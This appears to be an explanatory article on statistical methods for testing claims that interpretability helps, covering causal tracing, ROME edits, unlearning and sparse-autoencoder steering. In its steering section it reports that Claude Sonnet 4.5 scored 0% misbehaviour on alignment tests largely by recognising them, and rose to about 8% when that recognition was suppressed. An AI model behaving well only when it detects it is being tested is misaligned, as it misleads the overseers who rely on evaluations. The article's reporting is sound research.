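# Effect sizes and statistical practice in claims that interpretability findings are useful

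## How a claim that interpretability is useful can be tested

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. A language model learns from text rather than from rules written by a programmer, so even its developers cannot directly see why it gives a particular answer. Researchers might look for the parts of the network that hold a given fact or make the model refuse a request. They often claim that this knowledge is useful because it helps people correct the fact or change the refusals.

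Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count interpretability work as actionable only if its insights guide decisions that people would not have made otherwise. This is hard to test because it requires a comparison. If a team studies a model, changes it and likes the result, we still need to know what the same effort would have achieved without the study, or with a study whose findings were wrong.

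### The parts of a network and the ways to change them

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer takes in a long list of numbers, updates it and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are called activations. They vary with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed while the model runs. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers. Each contains a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately, and 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers often give a layer's depth as a fraction, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

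Model editing changes a model's weights. A researcher might alter one matrix in one layer so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then check that it still places the Louvre in Paris.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A researcher adds or subtracts a direction, which is a list of numbers, often the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on the opposite kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case at the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

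To find such directions, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary may have sixteen times as many entries as there are numbers in the activations. Each entry, or feature, has its own direction and usually a written description, which a person or another language model infers from the texts that activate the feature.

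A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. They usually test this claim by disabling everything outside the circuit, for instance by replacing each outside component's output with its average, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose a team reports that a handful of attention heads represent truthfulness, and that pushing on those heads makes the model more truthful. A reader can take away three claims:

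1. The explanation is accurate. Those heads do represent truthfulness in the network's own computation.
2. An intervention based on the explanation works. Pushing on those heads makes the answers more truthful.
3. The explanation predicts where, or how well, interventions work. Those heads are better places to push than other heads, or heads that the explanation marks more strongly respond more.

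Any of these can hold while the others fail. Lucius Bushnaq gave an example of how accuracy can fail in a comment under the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), by Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. In his example, a network draws animals from fifty general variables, such as furriness and length of tail. An SAE trained on its later layers might well produce a neat "giraffe" feature because giraffes recur in the data, even though no computation in those layers uses "giraffe" as a variable. Steering along that feature might still produce giraffes, in which case the intervention would work even though the account of the mechanism was wrong.

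Researchers tend to offer a successful intervention as evidence for the explanation, and readers infer the third claim on their own. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strong such evidence is. They took a published method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The method fits a probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to distinguish true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. The method treats the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the location of truthfulness. For each of these heads, it computes the difference between the average activation on true answers and on false ones, and adds a scaled copy of that difference to the head's activations while the model generates text. Wang and Veitch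 scored the output by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so evasive answers score low even if they are truthful.

Wang and Veitch drew 16 heads at random, applied the same method to them, and repeated this sixteen times. At first, the localised heads outperformed the random ones, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups were really alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in sixty million tries.

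Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple difference of averages with an optimised edit. They used pairs of true and false answers to train the best small edit they could confine to a chosen set of heads. With this optimised edit, the localised heads did about as well as an edit spread over all the heads in the model, but the random heads that had failed before often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 single heads. Five were as effective as the full edit, and none of those five had a high probe accuracy.

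The first comparison was misleading because the probe and the steering direction come from the same activations. At a head where the probe does badly, the estimated direction may be mostly noise, so steering along it may fail even if the head could change the behaviour.

This experiment supports only a narrow version of the third claim. Probe accuracy predicted where the crude recipe works, so it is useful to anyone limited to that recipe, but it did not predict where a better intervention works. A claim of the third kind therefore has to name its intervention method. The first claim is harder to settle, because an optimised edit shows what a site can be made to do, not what it ordinarily does. Wang and Veitch are firmer, and see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located at a site that does no better than a random one. They also report that the localised heads kept a slight advantage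 when the model had to choose among fixed answers instead of writing its own. These results come from one concept in one fairly small model, so they show that the inference can fail but not how often it does.

Methods such as causal tracing estimate which activations matter to an answer, and their findings can suggest where to edit a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a successful edit at a suggested site does not show that success rises with the strength of the localisation, that the site is necessary, or that it is the best one available. Testing any of these claims requires data from sites that the method does not suggest.

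Researchers sometimes state the third claim outright, as in the title of a note by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner in Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026), "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior". A test of that claim has to cover many features, including ones with weak connections.

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability methods should also be compared with methods that need no interpretability, such as prompting (asking the model in words) and fine-tuning (further training). They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". An explanation could identify the best head in the network to intervene on, and a sentence in the prompt could still work better.

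### Who doubts that the field is useful

In the 2023 dialogue, two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, debated mechanistic interpretability with Neel Nanda, a leading practitioner. This branch of interpretability tries to reverse-engineer networks from their components up. Greenblatt thought the work was very far from useful, partly because it explained so little of what models do. Nanda agreed that it was not useful outside interpretability at the time, but was reluctant to say "very far".

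Much of the argument was about how much of a model's performance an explanation should recover. The test replaces a component with code that does only what the explanation describes, and measures how much performance comes back compared with replacing the component's output by its average. For induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, Shlegeris guessed 10 to 20%. Nanda's best example was a head in the small model GPT-2 Small that suppresses the copying of earlier words, where the explanation recovered 77%, or 30 to 40% in a more specific version. Greenblatt wanted something like 99%. By a rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, so a 90% explanation might cover only abilities that weaker and safer models share. Nanda found this compelling, but replied that the differences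 that matter for safety probably lie in a few crucial places, and that explaining an important part of a mechanism may be enough.

This dispute is mostly about the first claim, from which usefulness is then inferred. Both sceptics also asked for a more direct test, using the methods on a real task and comparing them with the alternatives. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved towards such tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team regrets spending much of 2024 judging SAEs by how closely they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. It could not say what a lower reconstruction error implied about what SAEs can do. The team now favours "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal.

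In the discussion paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) answers doubters with a list of improvements he credits to the field, such as better state space models, a rival to the standard architecture, which followed from the discovery of induction heads. These are case histories in which understanding came before the improvement, and nobody can check whether the improvement would have happened without it. Potts also counts free-form, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, which makes examples easier to find. He concedes that the field lacks a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it through training and system prompts, and as far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to a safety success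 story, though it supports the second claim.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team's main aim used to be fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and that it now puts more weight on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. This is a good argument that people need interpretability to work, but measurement is still needed to show whether a given method does.

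### Measuring how much an explanation predicts

To test the third claim, a researcher measures how strongly the explanation marks each of many sites and how well an intervention succeeds at each one. The table below gives invented data for twelve components in three layers, with the four values in each cell listed in the same component order.

| Layer | Explanation score | Success of an edit there |
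|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 10%, 30%, 10%, 30% |
| Middle | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 40%, 60%, 40%, 60% |
| Late | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Over all twelve components it is 0.86, which looks excellent. The variance explained, R², is the share of the variation in success that a regression accounts for:

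R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

With a single predictor, R² equals the square of the correlation r. Here R² is 0.73, so a paper could report that the explanation accounts for 73% of the variation in editing success.

Within each of the three layers, the correlation between score and success is exactly zero. In the early layer, for example, the components with a score of 1 succeed 10% and 30% of the time, and so do the components with a score of 3. The pooled correlation arises entirely because scores and success both rise with depth, which makes depth a confound.

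Incremental R² is the rise in R² when another predictor is added to a regression. In the example, depth alone gives an R² of 0.86, and adding the explanation score leaves it at 0.86, an increment of zero. If a researcher enters the score first, it gets 0.73 and depth adds only 0.12, which makes the score look like the main predictor. It is fair to enter depth first and measure what the explanation adds, because anyone can read off a layer's number without any analysis.

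Partial correlation gets at the same thing by another route. Predict the score from depth, predict success from depth, and correlate what is left over of each. For score x, success y and depth z:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In the example, r_xy is 0.857, and r_xz and r_yz are both 0.926. The product of r_xz and r_yz is also 0.857, so the partial correlation between x and y, controlling for z, is zero. In real data it is rarely exactly zero. A confound can also hide a relation that exists within every layer.

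Often a researcher only needs to know which feature to try first, so only the order matters. Rank correlations compare two orderings and ignore the distances between values, so one extreme value cannot dominate the result. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's τ is the share of all item pairs that the two orderings rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

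Suppose an explanation ranks five features A, B, C, D, E by how well steering with them should work, and experiments find the order B, A, C, D, E. One of the ten pairs is in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ is 0.8 and Spearman's ρ is 0.9. If the experiments instead find E, A, B, C, D, the explanation has ranked the best feature last. Four pairs are now in the wrong order, so τ drops to 0.2, which means 60% of pairs are in the right order. ρ drops further, to 0, because it uses squared rank differences, which give a large misplacement more weight. Neither coefficient gives the share of variation in steering success that the explanation accounts for.

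### Chance, repeated testing and plans made in advance

All the measures so far are effect sizes, which describe how large a relation is. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if no relation existed, and by convention researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the effect size. For example, a correlation of 0.03 between explanation score and steering success has a p-value of about 0.77 in a sample of 100 features but about 0.003 in a sample of 10,000, so only the larger sample gives a significant result. In both samples R² is 0.03 squared, or 0.0009, which means the explanation score accounts for 0.09% of the variance in steering success. A feature whose score is one standard deviation above the average does, on average, 0.03 standard deviations better at steering. SAE dictionaries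 contain many thousands of features, so it is easy to collect a sample large enough to make almost any relation significant.

A tiny p-value does not make up for a badly framed comparison. Wang and Veitch found a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the localised heads. This reflected a real difference under one method, not a fluke of sampling, but the difference disappeared under a better method.

Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. A team that tries five explanation scores in each of four layers has run twenty tests. If the tests are independent, no relation exists in any of them, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Readers of a paper that reports only the positive result cannot tell that the other tests were run.

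The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but many real effects fail the stricter test. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the first k results significant. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence.

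Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.01 and keeps only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the values, in order, with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and keeps every value up to the last one that meets its threshold. That is the third, so the procedure keeps the first three, including 0.022, which is slightly above its own threshold. Both corrections account only for chance. Researchers also use null models because a pattern that passes either correction might appear just as readily in a network with random weights.

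Both corrections need a complete count of the tests, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. A researcher who looks at a plot, drops a layer that seems odd and switches from one success measure to another has run extra comparisons without writing them down. The remedy is preregistration. Before seeing the test data, the researcher records the hypotheses, the measures and the result that will count as a pass, ideally in a public, dated document. For a claim of the third kind, the record might specify the layers, the explanation score, the intervention and a minimum incremental R² over depth. At least one interpretability study, on whether locating sign errors helps to correct them, has been preregistered. A team can still explore part of its data freely, provided that it fixes the plan before opening the held-out remainder and uses that remainder only once.

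## Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Some of the best evidence on whether an explanation predicts where interventions work comes from editing single facts in language models, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which estimates which parts of a model supply a fact, and a method for overwriting the fact there. The overwriting worked well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found the right place. A year later, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing results with the success of the edits, fact by fact, and found almost no connection.

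### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researcher saves all its activations and the probability it gives to the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The model loses much of its information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" usually drops.
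3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts one saved activation back, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information about the fact.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. Hase and colleagues express each one as the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

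tracing effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For one Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.47, the tracing effect would be 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51.

Restoring the output of a single multilayer perceptron (MLP) usually changes little, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restore five, which means their tracing effect "at layer 6" covers layers 4 to 8.

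### From tracing averages to ROME

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. As expected, the effect of restoration also peaked in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer.

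From this they inferred that MLPs in the middle layers look up what the model knows about a subject as it reads the end of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in one of these MLPs as a lookup table. A key that represents the subject retrieves a value that holds facts about it. An edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end with the subject, and average the activations that enter W at the subject's last token. This is the key, k.
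2. Search for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, say "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. This is the new value, v.
3. Change W so that k retrieves v, while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Their later method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once by spreading the change over several adjacent layers.

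ROME edits an MLP in the early or middle layers, at the last token of the subject, a location that Meng and colleagues chose using the tracing averages. In GPT-J, the model that Hase and colleagues later studied, the default is layer 6. On CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, ROME scored 89.2 with GPT-2 XL, and the best alternative scored 66.9. The score combines how often the edit works, how often it also works on reworded prompts, and how often it leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged.

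To check the location itself, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, close to the tracing peak. The paper describes the match as "strong correlations" but gives no coefficient. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, which fits poorly with using tracing to choose a layer. If so, tracing might identify a band of suitable layers, but there would be no reason to expect it to identify the best one within the band.

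### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues object that this check compares one average with another. Tracing effects and editing success can peak in the same layers on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help in editing it.

They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. From a tenth of CounterFact they kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, about a third of those they tried, so that there was some knowledge to locate. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 (their appendix has 24 instead of 25). As the tracing effect for a layer, they took the largest effect at any token. To measure success they used the rewrite score, where p is the probability of the new, false answer:

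rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score across the 652 facts was -0.13, with a p-value below 0.001. Facts with larger tracing effects at the default editing layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The minus sign deserves little weight because the squared correlation is only 0.017, and the correlation shrinks to -0.006 with the unscaled measures that Meng and colleagues used. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero even without this change.

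Hase and colleagues then pooled all 5,868 edits from the nine layers and fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The R² was 0.947 with the layer alone, entered as nine categories, and 0.016 with the tracing effect alone. With both, and a separate tracing slope for each layer, the R² was 0.948. Adding the tracing effect to the layer therefore explained another 0.1 percentage points of the variance in the rewrite score.

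That gain looks small partly because the layer leaves only 5.3% of the variance unexplained. A gain of 0.1 percentage points is about 2% of that remainder, or between 1% and 3% allowing for rounding. The relation is still weak, but the share of the remaining variance describes tracing more fairly than the share of the total.

### How one layer produces the 94.7%

The other half of the comparison needs more correction. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Differences among eight layers that all score between 96% and 100% can hardly explain 94.7% of the variance.

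The numbers in the appendix imply that nearly all of the 94.7% comes from the gap between the last layer and the other eight. The regression on layer alone had a root mean squared error of 0.073, so by the formula for R², the total variance is 0.073²/(1 − 0.947), or about 0.10. The averages for the other eight layers all lie between 0.96 and 1, so differences among them can contribute a variance of at most 0.0004, which is 0.4% of that total.

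If one ninth of the edits are at the last layer, layer 28, and their average score is d below the average elsewhere, the variance between the two groups is (1/9)(8/9)d². Setting this equal to 94.7% of the total variance of 0.10 gives a d of about 0.98 (or 0.93 if the regression omitted layer 6). Edits therefore almost always fail at the last layer and almost always succeed at the others, so the high R² for "choice of layer" reflects the difference between layer 28 and the rest.

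This is a ceiling effect, and it also weakens the case against tracing. When nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeds, success varies little, so even a good localisation method might show a correlation near zero.

Hase and colleagues also report measures with more room to vary. Their paraphrase score applies the rewrite formula to reworded prompts, and their neighbourhood score measures how well the edit leaves similar subjects unchanged. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in the paraphrase score, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points, about 3% of the remainder. For the average of all three scores, tracing added 0.9 points. R² does not show the direction of a relation, and the relation between tracing and this average score was somewhat negative at most layers. The ceiling effect makes the headline comparison unreliable, but tracing was still not a useful predictor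 on the measures with more room to vary.

Other checks gave the same result. For the 74 facts whose largest tracing effects are in only a few layers, where location ought to matter more, tracing added 0.2 points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

### Four other editing problems

Inserting a false fact may simply be the wrong task for a method that locates true ones. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants, each closer in some respect to causal tracing:

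- **Tracing Reversal** makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact Amplification** raises the probability of the true answer further.
- **Fact Forcing** makes the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy.

They tested these variants and the original problem with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. That makes twenty combinations. The table shows the original problem with three measures of success, and one combination for each variant.

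| Problem and method | Success measure | R², layer alone | R², tracing alone | R², both | Gain as a share of what layer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact, ROME | Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 | 2% |
| False fact, ROME | Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 | 3% |
| False fact, ROME | Average of three scores | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 | 2% |
| Tracing Reversal, ROME | Rewrite | 0.294 | 0.017 | 0.310 | 2% |
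| Fact Erasure, ROME | Rewrite | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 | under 1% |
| Fact Amplification, five-layer fine-tuning | Rewrite | 0.424 | 0.010 | 0.436 | 2% |
| Fact Forcing, five-layer fine-tuning | Rewrite | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 | 9% |

The last row has the largest gain in rewrite score of all twenty, at 3.2 points, followed by Fact Forcing with one-layer fine-tuning, at 2.7 points. In both cases the relation was positive, as the localisation hypothesis predicts, and tracing accounted for about 9% of the variance that the layer left unexplained. With ROME and MEMIT, however, tracing added less than one point even for Fact Forcing.

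Fact Forcing is also the problem that most resembles causal tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to restore the true answer. Hase and colleagues concede that it has little practical use, because nobody needs to correct a model's answers about subjects they have deliberately scrambled. Fact Erasure is much closer to a task people care about, and tracing added at most 0.3 points on it.

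The p-values alone would make tracing seem much more useful. Adding tracing improved the regression with a p-value below 0.0001 in fourteen of the twenty combinations, but only two of those fourteen gained more than 1.5 points. With thousands of edits, a test can detect a relation far too weak to help anyone choose a layer.

### Choosing a layer for one fact

The correlation of -0.13 compares different facts at the same layer. Someone who wants to edit a fact has a different problem, since the fact is given and the layer is open. The two can come apart, as in this invented example:

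| | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Edit success, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 13 | Edit success, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 80% | 0.4 | 70% |
| Fact B | 0.1 | 90% | 0.3 | 100% |

At each layer, the fact with the larger tracing effect is harder to edit, so tracing effect and editing success are negatively correlated across facts. Yet each fact is easier to edit at the layer where its tracing effect is larger. Tracing therefore identifies the better layer for both facts, while the layer number alone does not, because average success is 85% at both layers. This difference between the correlation across facts and the pattern within each fact can arise when some facts have large tracing effects and resist editing at every layer.

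The pooled regressions do not rule this out, because they adjust for layers but not for facts. Adding a term for each fact would remove differences in how hard the facts are to edit. A more direct test would be to edit each fact at its own tracing peak and compare the results with those from editing every fact at layer 6.

Such a test could hardly favour tracing on ROME's rewrite score, because edits at layer 6 already average 99% and choosing layers fact by fact could add at most about one point. Edits at layer 6 succeed almost every time, even though many facts have their tracing peak at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. This is good support for Hase and colleagues' practical advice to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer. It is weaker support for their broader claim that tracing gives no insight into which layer is best, because edits at almost any layer score well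 on this measure.

### What tracing may still be good for

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing answers a different question from editing, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing estimates where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas an editor wants to know where changing the weights will alter the answer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to the earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues.

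ROME's procedure makes this plausible. Its second step searches for an MLP output that produces the new answer, so it may find one even at a layer that contributed little to the old answer. Wang and Veitch found that their optimised edits often worked just as well at random attention heads. They add that some uses of localisation need a stricter standard. For example, monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require showing that those heads are the only ones involved, or at least that the model cannot do without them.

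Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But they note that this evidence again consists of averages, and that a regression over individual facts would be stronger.

### The same question in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated both tracing and editing in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, alongside conventional models of similar size. Masked diffusion models are a newer kind of language model. Instead of writing from left to right, they start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In all the models, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, although the effects were weaker in the diffusion models.

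They then moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared the success rate of MEMIT edits at each position with the average tracing effect in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

The correlation of 0.98 does not contradict the -0.13 from GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts, as Meng and colleagues had done, and used different sets of facts for tracing and editing. Adjacent windows share three of their four layers, so the correlation is based on far fewer independent observations than there are windows. Depth may also be a confound, as it can be in steering, since both curves fall towards the later layers.

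In Dream, tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers, but editing kept working across a much broader range of layers. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in that model, with rank correlations of 0.98, so the mismatch is unlikely to come from a fault specific to tracing. Facts could also be edited effectively in layers other than those that matter most for recalling them. Park and Jo therefore tried every layer to choose where to edit.

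Their results also complicate the defence based on token position. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded only 62% of the time there, compared with 91% at the subject's last token.

Even editing well-chosen layers did not guarantee success. In LLaDA, the success rate fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. Park and Jo traced the failure to the search for the new value, which had considered only the state in which every answer token is blank. When they included partly filled answers in the search and edited the same layers, the success rate for four-token answers rose to 73%.

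### Location and unlearning

Editing a fact where the model stores it might matter more for removing the fact than for replacing it. An edit elsewhere in the network can override the old answer with a new one, but the old one may still be recoverable. Unlearning aims to remove a particular item of knowledge, such as a person's phone number, from a trained model and keep everything else.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested three localisation methods on facts about invented authors, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They restricted unlearning to the 10% of MLP vectors that each method ranked as most relevant to the facts, and compared the results with unlearning restricted to a random 10%. On two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, the random vectors did better in all twelve comparisons, although some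 margins were very small.

These methods might have failed because they picked the wrong vectors. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, letting all its weights change.
2. They chose a random 10% of the MLP vectors and trained the model on the facts it should later forget, changing only those vectors.
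3. They ran unlearning on the same vectors, and separately on a different random 10%.

Knowing the true location made no clear difference. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the true location did better in nine comparisons and the random one in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. Each condition had only five random seeds, so the tests could have missed a modest effect, but the near-even split does not suggest one.

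In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted knowledge in known places, and reached a more favourable view of localisation. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, letting each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested whether existing unlearning methods change the weights that hold the details to be forgotten. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from this set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method reached 0.515.

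Boglioni and colleagues compared these methods with an "oracle" that is given the right weights and changes only those. After unlearning with the oracle, the model's answers still matched 1.6% of the tokens in the email addresses. The figure was 17.7% with the best existing method and 63.2% with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that uses earlier tracing results to choose its layers. The oracle also held up best when the researchers trained the model further on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses 200 times. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

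The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but did not test whether further training could restore the knowledge. In their models, the facts to keep could occupy any weights, including the ones that unlearning changed. Boglioni and colleagues stored the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights, which favors any method that is given the boundary between them. Their oracle also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, so location may not account for all of its advantage. Applying the oracle's objective to a random set of weights of the same size, and then attacking the result, would show how much location contributes.

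Tests on knowledge that researchers had not planted also suggest that lasting removal may depend on where the model is changed. The benchmark in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) covers hundreds of concepts, each matched to a vector that researchers had located in a model's weights. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Directly disabling the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks.

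The localisation method may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared methods such as causal tracing, which look for components that affect the output, with a method that looks for the MLP layers where the model first retrieves a fact. The resulting edits and unlearning differed greatly in robustness. They favour the retrieval layers because a change further along may block only one route to the answer. If the model still retrieves the fact, an attacker may be able to extract it another way.

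## Interpretability scores and steering across 90 sparse autoencoders

Researchers often train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope that features people can understand will also be good for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs to test this. SAEs with more understandable features tended to steer better, though differences in sparsity may account for part of the link. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, the correlation fell to about zero. They read this as a sign that interpretability doesn't matter for the best steering features, but selecting features this way could produce the same result by itself.

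The 90 SAEs cover every combination of three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE architectures and six levels of sparsity. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. L0 ranges from about 50 to about 820, out of 16,384 features. All the SAEs for a given model use activations from the same middle layer, so layer depth cannot confound comparisons within a model, but the results may not hold at other layers.

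### How the two scores are made

The interpretability score comes from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of SAE tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. A language model acts as both writer and judge, and scores one feature as follows:

1. It reads 15 passages of 21 tokens that activate the feature, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a short description of what the feature responds to.
2. It reads that description with 14 new passages, four that activate the feature and ten drawn at random, without highlights. It lists the passages that it expects to activate the feature.
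3. The score is the share of the 14 passages that it classifies correctly.

Wang and colleagues averaged this score over 100 features from each SAE. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "none" is right on 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%, so a score of 80% is only about 9 points better.

The steering score comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Wang and colleagues steered with each of the 100 features while the model answered ten ordinary instructions. They used five instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths, and the other five to measure the result. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each output 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept in the feature's description (C), whether it is relevant to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The harmonic mean combines the ratings:

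steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

An output rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. Steering with a feature therefore scores 0 if it adds the concept but produces gibberish, or if it leaves a fluent answer unchanged.

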